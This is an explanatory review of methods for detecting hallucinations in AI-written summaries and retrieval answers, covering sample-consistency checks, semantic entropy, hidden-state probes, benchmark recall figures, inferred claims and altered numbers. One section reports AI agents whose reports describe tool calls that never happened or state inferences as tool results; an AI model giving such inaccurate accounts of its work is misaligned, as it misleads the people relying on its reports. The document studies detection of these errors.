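### Agreement between repeated samples

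Some detectors don't need a source. They have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ, since a made-up detail should change from one attempt to the next. The best-known example is SelfCheckGPT. In the version that Yu and colleagues ran, the model writes ten more answers from the same source. A language model then judges whether each one supports the original answer, scoring 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for unclear. The average of these scores is the inconsistency score, and the threshold is 0.5.

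This works for a detail like the invented happy hour in the previous section, if the model gives different hours each time. It works badly for an inferred claim. Suppose the model blames the buffet in its original answer and in eight of the ten samples, and the other two don't support the claim. The inconsistency score is 0.2, and the detector accepts the answer. The more natural a wrong conclusion is, the more often the model will repeat it, and the lower its inconsistency score will be.

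Semantic entropy is a related method that groups the sampled answers by meaning. If a share *p* of the samples falls into each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the groups. Ten answers that split seven to three have an entropy of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, whether they are all right or all wrong.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method on summaries of invented financial texts, which a language model wrote to invite particular errors. Some texts place two events side by side without linking them, some limit every claim to one region or quarter, and some contain pairs of similar claims that are easy to merge. For 99% of the hallucinated summaries, the samples all fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly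 chosen hallucinated summary scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, was 0.50 for GPT-4.1-mini's summaries and 0.49 for GPT-5.4's, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This does not show that the models repeated the same error 99% of the time, because the researchers grouped two summaries together if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were at least 90% similar. Two summaries that differ in a single figure could easily meet that threshold. A related score that uses the similarity values directly, without grouping, reached an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping discarded. But on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, the same score did no better than chance (0.47).

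The model's confidence in its own words can help when all samples agree, but not reliably. Pawar and colleagues computed an uncertainty score from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it chose and to the alternatives. When all samples fell into one group, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower uncertainty score than the median correct answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly concludes that errors from wrong knowledge can stay confident and consistent, and that comparison with outside evidence is the most direct way to find them.

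In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors that survive rewording always escape these detectors. They put factual questions to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without giving them a source. They asked each question in up to 30 other wordings and with different instructions and settings. They called an error persistent if no version of the question led the model to give the right answer or express doubt, and recoverable if some version produced the right answer. They then ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, which had access only to the original question.

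The detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones, so persistence alone made no real difference. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the miss rate for persistent errors rose to 50%, while that for recoverable errors stayed at 36%. The invitation moved most of the formerly persistent errors into a separate class for expressed doubt, and persistent errors fell from 36% of all wrong answers to 4%. The remaining 4% were errors that the models asserted even when invited to express doubt. Results varied widely between the seven detectors, so 50% is a rough average. These were errors of knowledge, whereas an inferred claim in a summary may persist because the source suggests it.

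Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found that the semantic entropy signal can even reverse with very weak models. For models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

### Probes of a model's internal states

As a model writes, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the word belongs to a hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used the simplest kind, which computes

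*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The probe takes the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and adds almost no computation to generating the text.

The researchers labelled only entities such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and can usually be checked with a web search. They had several models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each entity as supported or not. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's own layers. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, reached 0.71. The labels contain some errors. When the researchers planted 904 factual errors in rewritten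 Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly labelled 16% of the unchanged entities as unsupported.

A probe of this kind suits some small factual modifications, since a changed date or name is an entity. The other kinds may contain no incorrect entity for it to flag. In "the buffet made 100 people ill", the only obvious entity is the number, which is right. "People who ate at the buffet fell ill" contains no names, dates or figures. The labels and the resulting probes sometimes picked up a broader false claim, such as that police had arrested a man "at his residence in San Diego", but the researchers had not designed them to.

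These probes also check truth rather than faithfulness to the source, so they should accept a correct year that the source doesn't give and flag a wrong date that the summary copies from the source. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier probes that other researchers trained to find conflicts with a source, so this limit comes from the training labels, not the method. Reading internal states seems worthwhile for confident errors. Among the uncertainty-based detectors that Kim and colleagues compared, those that used internal states were best at finding persistent errors. But probes need the model's hidden states, and companies that offer a model only as an online service don't normally provide access to them.

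### Four detectors on more complete labels

Yu and colleagues ran four existing detectors on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, in which annotators had marked many errors that the original labels omitted. RAGTruth++ has 408 answers and summaries. RAGTruth-Enhance has 2,675 outputs and also includes texts written from structured data. One of the four detectors, MetaQA, generates altered versions of an answer and checks each of them.

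| Detector | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.608 | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.233 | 0.921 | 0.545 | 0.907 |
| MetaQA | 0.216 | 0.941 | 0.102 | 0.853 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.143 | 0.843 | 0.167 | 1.000 |

When these detectors flagged an output, they were nearly always right, but on RAGTruth++ each of them accepted at least 73% of the outputs that contained a hallucination. These figures are for whole outputs, so a detector that catches only one of five errors in an output still gets full credit. Recall on the errors themselves can be much lower. LettuceDetect flagged 23% of the hallucinated outputs in RAGTruth++ but marked only 13.5% of the hallucinated characters.

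These results probably understate what some of the detectors can do. Yu and colleagues adapted three of the four (all but LettuceDetect) to use the source as the only evidence. This was a bigger change for MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT, which normally work without a source, than for HHEM, which already compares an answer with source passages. The researchers were also comparing these detectors with their own, partly on labels they had made themselves. And a detector with high precision and low recall may have too strict a threshold. A looser threshold would raise HHEM's recall but cause more false alarms.

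A model that reads the whole answer at once can still achieve higher recall. In a further test on RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, the source and the full answer and prompted it to mark the hallucinated spans. Its recall for whole outputs was 0.630 and its precision 0.861. It found many more of the bad answers than HHEM did, but it was poor at marking the right words, with a span F1 of 0.08. Having to look for a specific error may help a model detect that there is one, even when it marks the wrong place.

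HHEM and LettuceDetect have more than twice as high a recall on RAGTruth-Enhance as on RAGTruth++. The two datasets differ in their tasks and in how annotators looked for missed errors, and it isn't clear which difference accounts for the gap. Either way, a detector's recall means little without knowing which labels were used to measure it.

### Miss rates by kind of error

Few studies break down a detector's misses by type. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) provides the clearest contrast, comparing an automatic detector of numerical hallucinations in financial text with the consensus of human annotators on 50 samples.

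| Kind of error | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|
| Overt hallucination | 1.1% |
| Wrong absolute magnitude | 46.6% |
| Implicit claim | 45.7% |

The figure for implicit claims is the least certain because the annotators agreed only moderately on which claims were implicit (kappa = 0.45). The detector also looked for them by matching patterns of meaning, and a current LLM judge might well do better.

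Subtle errors are not always the harder ones to catch. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) looked at AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and databases and then report what they found. It compared a detector called NabaOS, which keeps a record of every tool call and checks the agent's report against it, with simpler methods. These are the shares of each kind of error that three of the methods caught:

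| Kind of error | Check against tool records | Agreement between samples | Text patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94% | 38% | 20% |
| Wrong count | 88% | 52% | 45% |
| Other wrong fact | 89% | 41% | 30% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82% | 55% | 15% |

Checking whether samples agreed caught a larger share of the inferences than of the invented tool calls, although reporting a search that never happened is a much bigger falsehood. Checking against the tool records caught a larger share of the invented calls, because a lookup shows that a made-up call has no matching record. For inferences, this check relied partly on the agent to label its own conclusions as inferences. When the agent labelled one as a tool result instead, the detector had to use a rougher comparison.

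Detectors that do pick up fine errors can also raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an audit of 606 flags that an automatic verifier raised on medical answers. Of these, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were the verifier's own mistakes. Most of the rest were differences between sources, and the others came from different versions of the guidelines. The most common real error was a wrong numeric threshold. The audit covered four versions of the question-answering system. Cases flagged in all four were real hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for cases flagged in only one.

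## Inferred claims that the source does not state

An inferred claim is one that the source makes likely but does not entail. A summary usually states such claims as confidently as the facts around them.

The likelihood of an inference often depends on information that the source leaves out. According to the ship operator's notice, most of the 100 sick people had eaten at the buffet. If 80% of everyone aboard ate there, about 80 of the 100 sick people would have eaten there even if the food was fine, so the notice would be no evidence against the buffet. If only 10% ate there, the notice would be strong evidence. The notice doesn't give this percentage, so a reader who blames the buffet has to assume one.

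The risk of a false claim also grows with each inference. If a summary contains five inferred claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A detector that has only the source can't identify which claims are false.

### Why models fill the gap

Language models learn to predict the next word in text written by people, who often draw conclusions. Harary and colleagues point out that the standard methods for choosing the next word favour likely text, which is often but not necessarily faithful to the source.

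Training on summaries can make this worse. One widely used collection, XSum, pairs news articles with short texts that were never written as summaries. Harary and colleagues give an example in which the article reports an attack on two men on Linn Road, and the reference summary adds the town, the county, and a gang with baseball bats and a hatchet. They cite Maynez and colleagues, who found that more than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contain factual inconsistencies. A model trained to imitate these texts learns to add plausible details.

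But that can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models infer more than older models trained specifically to summarise. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* compared GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B with BART, an older model of that kind, on everyday conversations. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by the two newer models and 1% of BART's. Making fewer crude mistakes increases a model's share of subtle ones, but it can't explain the whole difference here, because BART would have had to make about 38 times as many errors as the newer models, and it made far fewer than that.

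One inference is that Peyton is Cameron's daughter, based on Cameron calling Peyton "honey". The word also fits a partner. In another conversation, Greg calls Betsy "honey", and GPT-4 infers that the Johnny they are discussing is their son.

### The "US Army veteran"

The news report about the man who enlisted gives two dates. He was due to leave for basic training on 7 April 2014, and the Army ended his enlistment on 24 March at the request of its Criminal Investigation Command. To get from there to "A US Army veteran has been arrested", a writer has to reason roughly as follows:

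1. He enlisted in the Army. (The report states this.)
2. People who enlist go on to serve, so he served. (The writer adds this.)
3. He is no longer in the Army. (This follows from the report.)
4. Someone who has served and left is a veteran, so he is a veteran.

The second step is usually safe, but here the dates rule it out, so strictly speaking the source contradicts the claim. The inference seems reasonable only to a reader who stops at the word "enlisted". To catch the error, a detector has to connect that word with the two dates and the meaning of "veteran".

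MiniCheck and MiniTrue both accepted the sentence "A US Army veteran has been arrested." MiniTruePrefixes, which Harary and colleagues made by training MiniTrue further on unfinished text, rejected it. They suggest that the first two models failed because they were trained only on full sentences and handle fragments less well. This is doubtful, since the text reads as a full sentence. The further training also included summaries with deliberately inserted inferences, which may have helped more. One example, chosen to illustrate a success, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

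### The defamation suit

One source in RAGTruth discusses whether people associated with the University of Virginia and the fraternity Phi Kappa Psi could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation. Its reasoning is conditional, but Yu and colleagues describe a model's summary that presented it as settled fact.

The source states that damages would need to be established, but the summary says the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". The summary treats the requirement as unmet, but a lawyer would list the same requirement for a client with excellent evidence. The inference is tempting because people often mention a requirement when they doubt that someone can meet it.

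The summary also describes the fraternity's ability to sue as "limited due to the fact that it is not a public figure". This reverses the source's logic, because American law makes it harder for public figures to win defamation cases. Yu and colleagues class both errors as "inference stated as fact", although the claim about public figures conflicts with the source and the one about financial harm is only absent from it. This class accounts for 621 (17.5%) of the 3,540 hallucinated spans they added to RAGTruth's original labels.

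### Lost hedges and conditions

The claim about financial harm is hard to catch because it keeps the source's topic and most of its terms and changes only the certainty. Yu and colleagues' checker can miss this kind of change.

Yu and colleagues had already designed the step that splits an answer into claims to preserve negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". The problem therefore probably lies in the later step, in which a language model compares each claim with the source and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in the context. A claim that overstates a hedged passage belongs under the third label, but the rules for that label require the model to return no evidence from the source. The source contains an obviously relevant passage about the fraternity's finances, and having to leave it out may make the model more likely to choose "entailed", although they did not test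 this.

Language models are also poor at matching words to degrees of certainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models the summary statistics didn't solve the problem, so bad arithmetic was not the main cause.

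Six of the nine models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer. Choosing a phrase to express a number is also harder than keeping a "may" that is already in the source. A more direct reason for lost hedges may be that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, a finding from earlier work that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite.

### Failing in both directions

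A detector that accepts likely conclusions will miss cases like the veteran, but one that rejects everything the source doesn't state will flag valid conclusions. Harary and colleagues examined 30 false alarms by MiniTruePrefixes (the paper's "false negatives"), and many were valid conclusions flagged in this way.

| Main cause of the false alarm | Passages |
|---|---|
| The source supports the passage only through implicit reasoning | 13 |
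| No particular cause | 6 |
| The passage breaks off too early to judge | 4 |
| The passage paraphrases the source with little shared wording | 4 |
| The annotators' label is wrong | 2 |
| The passage depends on background knowledge | 1 |

With only 30 passages, the true share for implicit reasoning (43.3% here) could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%.

The analysis can't show whether the detector accepts too many inferences or too few. The researchers sorted the 30 hallucinations it missed using a different list of causes, which had no category for accepting an unsupported inference. If the detector had missed the veteran case, the researchers would have put it under similar wording or "generic" errors.

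Havaldar and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether models reject inferences. They distinguish explicit entailment, which follows from the wording and grammar of the premise, as in a paraphrase, from implied entailment, which requires more, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or an understanding of how people talk. They trained the same language model separately on four standard NLI datasets and measured how many entailments of each type each version recognised in their own dataset, INLI.

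| Training dataset | Explicit entailments recognised | Implied entailments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 98.3% | 71.4% |

Entailment models probably struggle with implied claims because they see few examples in training and mostly learn to recognise rewordings. Havaldar and colleagues estimate that implied entailments make up less than 10% of the entailments in the SNLI, MNLI and WANLI datasets, and about 16% in ANLI, which its creators filled with cases that had fooled earlier models.

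Training on INLI fixes much of this. With explicit and implied entailments merged into one label, a model's accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%, with little change on the older datasets. But such a model could well be worse at detecting hallucinations. In one INLI example, Jeanette has tried many times to resolve a noise problem with her neighbour and "reluctantly" files a complaint. The dataset labels as implied the claim that she thinks bad neighbours should be held accountable for their behaviour, though she may only want the noise to stop. In a summary of the dispute, that would be an inferred claim, and a detector trained on this label would learn to accept it.

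So some of the low figures in the table reflect caution that is appropriate for a strict checker. Havaldar and colleagues anticipate this in their full scheme, which labels explicit and implied entailment separately. They say that evaluating summaries would benefit from the distinction.

Some detectors reject far more than unsupported inferences. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a small test of RAGAS, a standard faithfulness metric, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the underlying model. RAGAS gave all 20 answers less than full marks, including five in which the author had found nothing wrong. It treated advice, arithmetic on figures from the source, and the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If any score below full marks counts as a flag, RAGAS agreed with the author on 15 of the 20 answers, the same number as a program that flags every answer.

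### Judges that rely on what they already believe

A language model can also accept an unsupported statement because it already classifies the statement as true without the source. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. They then replaced the hypothesis's original premise with one that mentioned the same people or things but did not support the hypothesis, and tested whether the model classified the hypothesis as entailed.

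In one example, the hypothesis is that George Bush is a politician from Texas. The original premise, that he was the governor of Texas, entails this, but it is replaced with the premise that he resided in Texas, which does not. A model relying only on the premise should almost always answer no for such altered pairs. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer yes when they had previously labeled the hypothesis true as when they had not. A manual check found that about 10% of the altered pairs were real entailments, so a few of the yes answers were correct. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

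This bias can make a judge look much better than it is. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can get this right by checking only whether the second statement is true. If the two statements are swapped, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer, because a company can own something that it built itself. McKenna and colleagues scored the models separately on cases where the shortcut gave the right answer and cases where it gave the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second.

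*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the bias does harm only when the model does not already believe the premise, because when a premise is true, the hypothesis tends to be true if it is entailed and false if it isn't. This tendency has exceptions. In Poliak's example, the premise (Boris Becker played tennis for Germany) and the hypothesis (he won Wimbledon) are both true, but the first doesn't entail the second. The argument is also little help in checking summaries, because the sources are often new or private documents, such as a ship operator's notice, that the model has no reason to believe or disbelieve.

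The models in these studies are old, and more recent evidence suggests a weaker effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They had nine models write sentences from short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some lists were accurate, some contained names or dates swapped in from elsewhere, and some contained invented names. The researchers rated 648 of the texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the list and compared their ratings with those of an LLM judge, Kimi K3.

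| Input facts | Judge's average score above the human score |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.35 |
| Invented | 0.25 |
| Swapped | 0.16 |

The judge scored more generously than the humans throughout, and by about 0.2 points more when the facts were accurate than when they were swapped. That gap is small on a five-point scale, but it matters for Kochelka and colleagues' question. Across the full dataset, Kimi K3 scored the models only 0.05 points lower on swapped facts than on accurate ones, and the judge's uneven leniency could easily account for that difference. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the difference at 0.18. Researchers using only that judge might have concluded that models have real trouble following swapped facts.

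Belief may not have caused the judge's leniency. When asked, the judges could not reliably tell which inputs were accurate, and they did not penalise sentences they thought false any more than the annotators did. The experiment also addresses a different question from the one McKenna and colleagues asked. It mainly tests whether a judge marks down a faithful sentence for being false, rather than whether it accepts a true sentence that the source doesn't support. In one output, Llama 4 Scout gave the correct year for the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, although the list it was given said 2013. A judge that knows the correct year might accept this unsupported date.

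Some developers write instructions that require the judge to use background knowledge. Under the faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), the judge must check whether the retrieved documents support each claim, not whether the claim is correct, but it must also mark common knowledge as supported. It can follow the second instruction only by using background knowledge. A claim also gets half a point if the documents contain related but incomplete evidence for it. An answer with nine supported claims and the claim that the buffet made 100 people ill could therefore score 0.95.

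### Is a likely inference an error?

Yu and colleagues take the strict view that, where the retrieved documents are the authoritative record, they must support every claim. Suppose a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so a model should not base its answer on what such plans usually include. The strict rule also lets anyone audit an answer by checking it against the documents. However, a detector that applies the rule will flag correct statements whenever the retrieved documents are incomplete.

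*AgenticSum* (2026) applies a stricter rule to summaries of clinical documents. Its judge accepts only what the document states explicitly and unambiguously, and rejects anything that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge. This protects patients from plausible guesses. But the same rule would also reject conclusions that must be true if the source is correct, such as George Harrison's age when he released an album, worked out from his date of birth and the album's date.

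One argument for allowing such inferences is that readers expect a writer to make sensible ones. Reiter notes that AI-written notes of medical consultations can contain inferences that are likely but not guaranteed, and asks whether these are hallucinations. He doesn't answer directly, but his general criterion is that a hallucination leads the reader to believe something untrue, so a correct inference would not count as one. That may be the right test of whether a note harms anyone, but a detector can't apply it from the source alone, because the source doesn't show whether the inference is correct.

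Reiter would also weigh errors by their consequences. Wrongly recording that a patient was vomiting is serious, but the same error about the patient's wife probably isn't. A reader who commented on his post added examples showing how much medical knowledge it can take to judge whether an inference is justified. A record of type 1 diabetes justifies saying that the patient depends on insulin, but a record of type 2 diabetes does not. The reader also pointed out that nobody can say anything useful about a patient without common-sense assumptions, such as that the patient has exactly one heart.

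A measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on whether inferred claims count as hallucinations. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) evaluated AI-written SOAP notes, a standard clinical format for recording the patient's account, examination findings, an assessment and a plan. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the evaluation allowed no inference. Allowing clinical inference reduced it to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. About three quarters of the original rate therefore came from inferences that the second method accepted, such as a diagnosis of reflux disease from heartburn and regurgitation. Most of the remaining hallucinations were invented medical history and unsupported medication entries.

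The similar averages don't prove that the second method and the annotators objected to the same statements. If the doctor never made the diagnosis, a note that includes it also attributes the model's judgement to the doctor, a problem that neither rate measures. Even *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, which defends some circumstantial inferences, treats medicine as a special case because inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar has greater consequences than inferring that two people are related.

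Other rules fall between the two positions. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, accepts valid deductions as long as they rest entirely on the source, for example by combining facts from several passages. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), which deals with what AI agents should remember about their users, also accepts inferences that an ordinary reader would draw from several independent signals. It rejects those that are merely plausible or rest on a single weak signal. Here is how the rules would probably apply to three examples:

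| Rule | Harrison was 25, from two dates | Reflux disease, from two symptoms | The buffet made 100 people ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| *GRACE* | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| *When to Remember, When to Abstain* | Accept | Probably accept | Reject |

The claim about the buffet and the word "veteran" both fail all three rules. The dispute is mainly about well-supported inferences, on which even careful annotators disagree. Havaldar and colleagues labelled 200 INLI examples themselves after a practice round and reached a kappa of 0.71, which is good but far from perfect agreement. They note that an implication may hold for some readers but not others, particularly across cultures.

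RAGTruth's labels are also inconsistent about whether to assume specialised background knowledge. Among the 60 mistakes that Harary and colleagues examined, one was a false alarm on a passage that the annotators had accepted using such knowledge. Another was a missed hallucination in a passage that the annotators had rejected because they did not assume it. A detector that followed either policy consistently would disagree with one of these two labels.

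The most useful solution for a benchmark is to label inferences separately, as INLI does. An auditor can then count them all as errors, and a hospital can accept some, without annotating the data again. For someone writing a summary, it is often simpler to avoid the inference. For example, "The patient reported heartburn and regurgitation" satisfies all three rules and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

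## Altered dates, counts and other small details

The source usually states the correct date or count, so a checker can catch an altered one by finding the right line and comparing the two. This should make such errors easier to catch than inferred claims, but some detectors never make the comparison.

### Forms of the error

Harary and colleagues had a model write flawed summaries for training. One of them summarizes a news report about an alliance between two small parties in New Zealand, and changes the report's "120-member parliament" to a "170-member parliament". Because the summary is about the alliance, a reader has little reason to check the size of the parliament.

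Models also make such errors without being instructed to. Liu and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth in which a model summarizing a news report changed the number of alleged attackers killed from three to four.

A simple program that looks up each of the summary's numbers in the source would probably catch the parliament error, but it would miss others. Suppose the operator of the ship in the earlier example adds that the 100 sick people are 95 passengers and 5 crew, and a summary reports "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers are in the source, but the summary gives the total number of sick people as the number of sick passengers. A checker would have to add the figures to notice that the total has risen to 105. The program would also flag the correct statement that one in twenty of the sick were crew, because the source doesn't contain "twenty".

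Models can change names too. Suppose the notice names the captain as Joe Doe and the summary calls him John Doe. The model has replaced an unusual name with a more familiar one, which makes the text more predictable, so a detector that looks for signs of low confidence may find none.

Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, give examples of several other forms, shortened here:

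| Detail | Source | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | About 15 million euros | About 15 million dollars |
| Time limit | Within three years | In thirty years |
| Gender | Mr Francis Decourrière | Mrs Francis Decourrière |
| Pronoun | The questions you have raised | The questions we raised |
| Direction of change | The population fell in 210 of 280 municipalities | The population rose in most of the 280 municipalities |

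### Why similarity measures barely react

Many automatic measures score how similar a text is to its source or to a correct version. The simplest ones count shared words. The correct sentence "On 12 March the operator reported that 100 people aboard had fallen ill" has 13 words. A version that changes the date to "21 March" shares 12 of them, or 92%. A faithful rewording, "The company said on 12 March that a hundred people were sick", shares only 6 of its 12 words. A detector that required 90% shared words would accept the wrong date and reject the rewording.

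Other measures compare embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing embeddings detects paraphrases better than comparing word counts, but one wrong word still has little effect. BERTScore, a common measure, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. If two 13-word sentences differ only in that one has "21" and the other has "12", and these numbers have a similarity of 0.8, the score is (12 + 0.8) / 13 ≈ 0.98. Even with a similarity of 0, the score would be 0.92, or 0.99 in a 100-word summary.

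The embedding similarity between the right and the wrong word is also rarely close to 0, because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. Different dates appear in much the same contexts, and so do opposites such as "support" and "oppose".

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, ran into this problem when they asked language models to correct wrong scientific terms. BERTScore was above 0.85 for several models that rarely gave the right term, so the researchers counted only exact matches. (BERTScore tends to be high even for loosely related texts, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds.)

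Low similarity is not a reliable sign of an error either. In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) had a language model rewrite paragraphs from scientific papers, some faithfully and some with errors. Experts then reviewed 3,407 rewrites that either had low confidence from a checking model or were supposedly faithful but had a similarity to the original below 0.9. The experts rejected only 129.

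### A detector that looks for each word in the source

A detector can avoid this dilution by scoring each word separately. Yamada and Arase built one such detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. They assumed that a model can predict a faithful word from the source but not a hallucinated one. The detector checks an output in four steps:

1. It replaces one token (a word or part of a word) in the output with a mask, which hides it.
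2. It feeds the source and the masked output into ModernBERT, the language model on which LettuceDetect is also built. ModernBERT produces a vector for the mask and for every token in the source.
3. It finds the source token whose vector is most similar to the mask's. The similarity is the confidence score.
4. It flags the hidden token if the score is below 0.68.

In training, the detector hides whole phrases and puts two masks in place of each. It adds two cosine similarities, one for each end of the best-matching phrase in the source:

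*c* = cos(**m**₁, **d**ᵢ) + cos(**m**₂, **d**ⱼ)

Here **m**₁ and **m**₂ are the vectors of the two masks, and **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ are the vectors of the first and last source tokens in the match. Training pushes this sum above 1.4 for faithful phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. Yamada and Arase write that they compute a single token's score the same way. But a single token has only one mask, so there seems to be only one similarity to compute. The threshold of 0.68 makes sense on that scale, where the training targets would be halved to 0.7 and 0.4.

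One example concerns two American employment laws, the ADA and the FEHA. The source passage states that the ADA applies to private employers with "four to fifteen employees". A model's answer gives that range for the FEHA instead, and says the ADA applies to employers with "twenty or more employees". When the detector hides "twenty", the best match in the source is "four", with a confidence of 0.471. This is below the threshold of 0.68, so the detector flags the word, and the match also shows the user the correct figure.

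In the other example, according to the source, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in lethal injections. The model writes that the association "has urged laws prohibiting pharmacists from participating". The detector matches the hidden word "urged" to "oppose" with a confidence of 0.787 and accepts it.

Yamada and Arase attribute this to the similar wording around the two verbs. The problem is worse than that explanation suggests, because the method hides each word when scoring it, so the word can't affect its own score. If "urged" is a single token, "opposed" in its place would also have scored 0.787. The detector finds the right evidence but never compares it with the word in the output. For the same reason, the low score for "twenty" must come from the words around it, such as "or more", which don't fit "four to fifteen".

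A detector that scores each word only from the words around it has a serious weakness with altered dates. If a summary gives "21 March" instead of "12 March" and everything else is right, the detector hides "21" and computes the same score as it would for "12". The wrong number is visible when the detector checks the neighbouring words and could lower their scores, but then the detector would flag the wrong words.

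Raising the threshold would not help much. Any threshold high enough to catch "urged" would also flag the three faithful words the researchers show, which score 0.723, 0.767 and 0.782.

### Conflict is harder to catch than baseless content

The detector's recall on RAGTruth, measured in characters, depends heavily on how the error relates to the source:

| Kind of error | Characters in answers | Recall in answers | Characters in summaries | Recall in summaries | Overall recall |
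|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evident baseless | 23,441 | 87.6% | 10,820 | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless | 5,545 | 91.2% | 1,020 | 37.7% | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 2,349 | 14.0% | 5,812 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | – | 339 | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The detector looks for content that has no close match in the source. Baseless content often has none, so the detector found most of it, whether evident or subtle. It missed most of the conflicts, which nearly always have a close match because the source discusses the same thing.

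Overall recall is higher for subtle errors than for evident ones in both classes, but subtle errors are not necessarily easier to catch. For baseless content, the detector did slightly better on subtle errors than on evident ones in answers, but clearly worse in summaries. The overall figure favours subtle errors partly because 84% of their characters are in answers, where recall is higher, compared with 68% for evident errors. For conflicts, there are too few subtle errors to compare. The detector found about 62 of their 339 characters, and one or two more phrases could have changed the result considerably.

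One of the researchers manually checked 700 words from 70 outputs and found the same gap between conflicting and baseless words. The detector wrongly accepted 32 of the 41 conflicting words but only 12 of the 71 baseless ones. It also wrongly flagged 74 of the 588 faithful words.

The detector's recall on baseless content comes with lower precision. In answers, its recall was 82.7% and its precision 40.9%, compared with 62.1% and 66.9% for LettuceDetect. In summaries, the two had similar recall (38.0% and 35.5%), but LettuceDetect was again more precise (60.2% against 42.8%).

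The label "subtle" does seem to matter for other detectors. Liu and colleagues split the hallucinated RAGTruth outputs into 866 with at least one evident error and 77 with only subtle ones:

| Judge | Flagged, with an evident error | Flagged, with only subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 78% |
| jev | 82% | 55% |
| Perplexity Decider | 71% | 42% |

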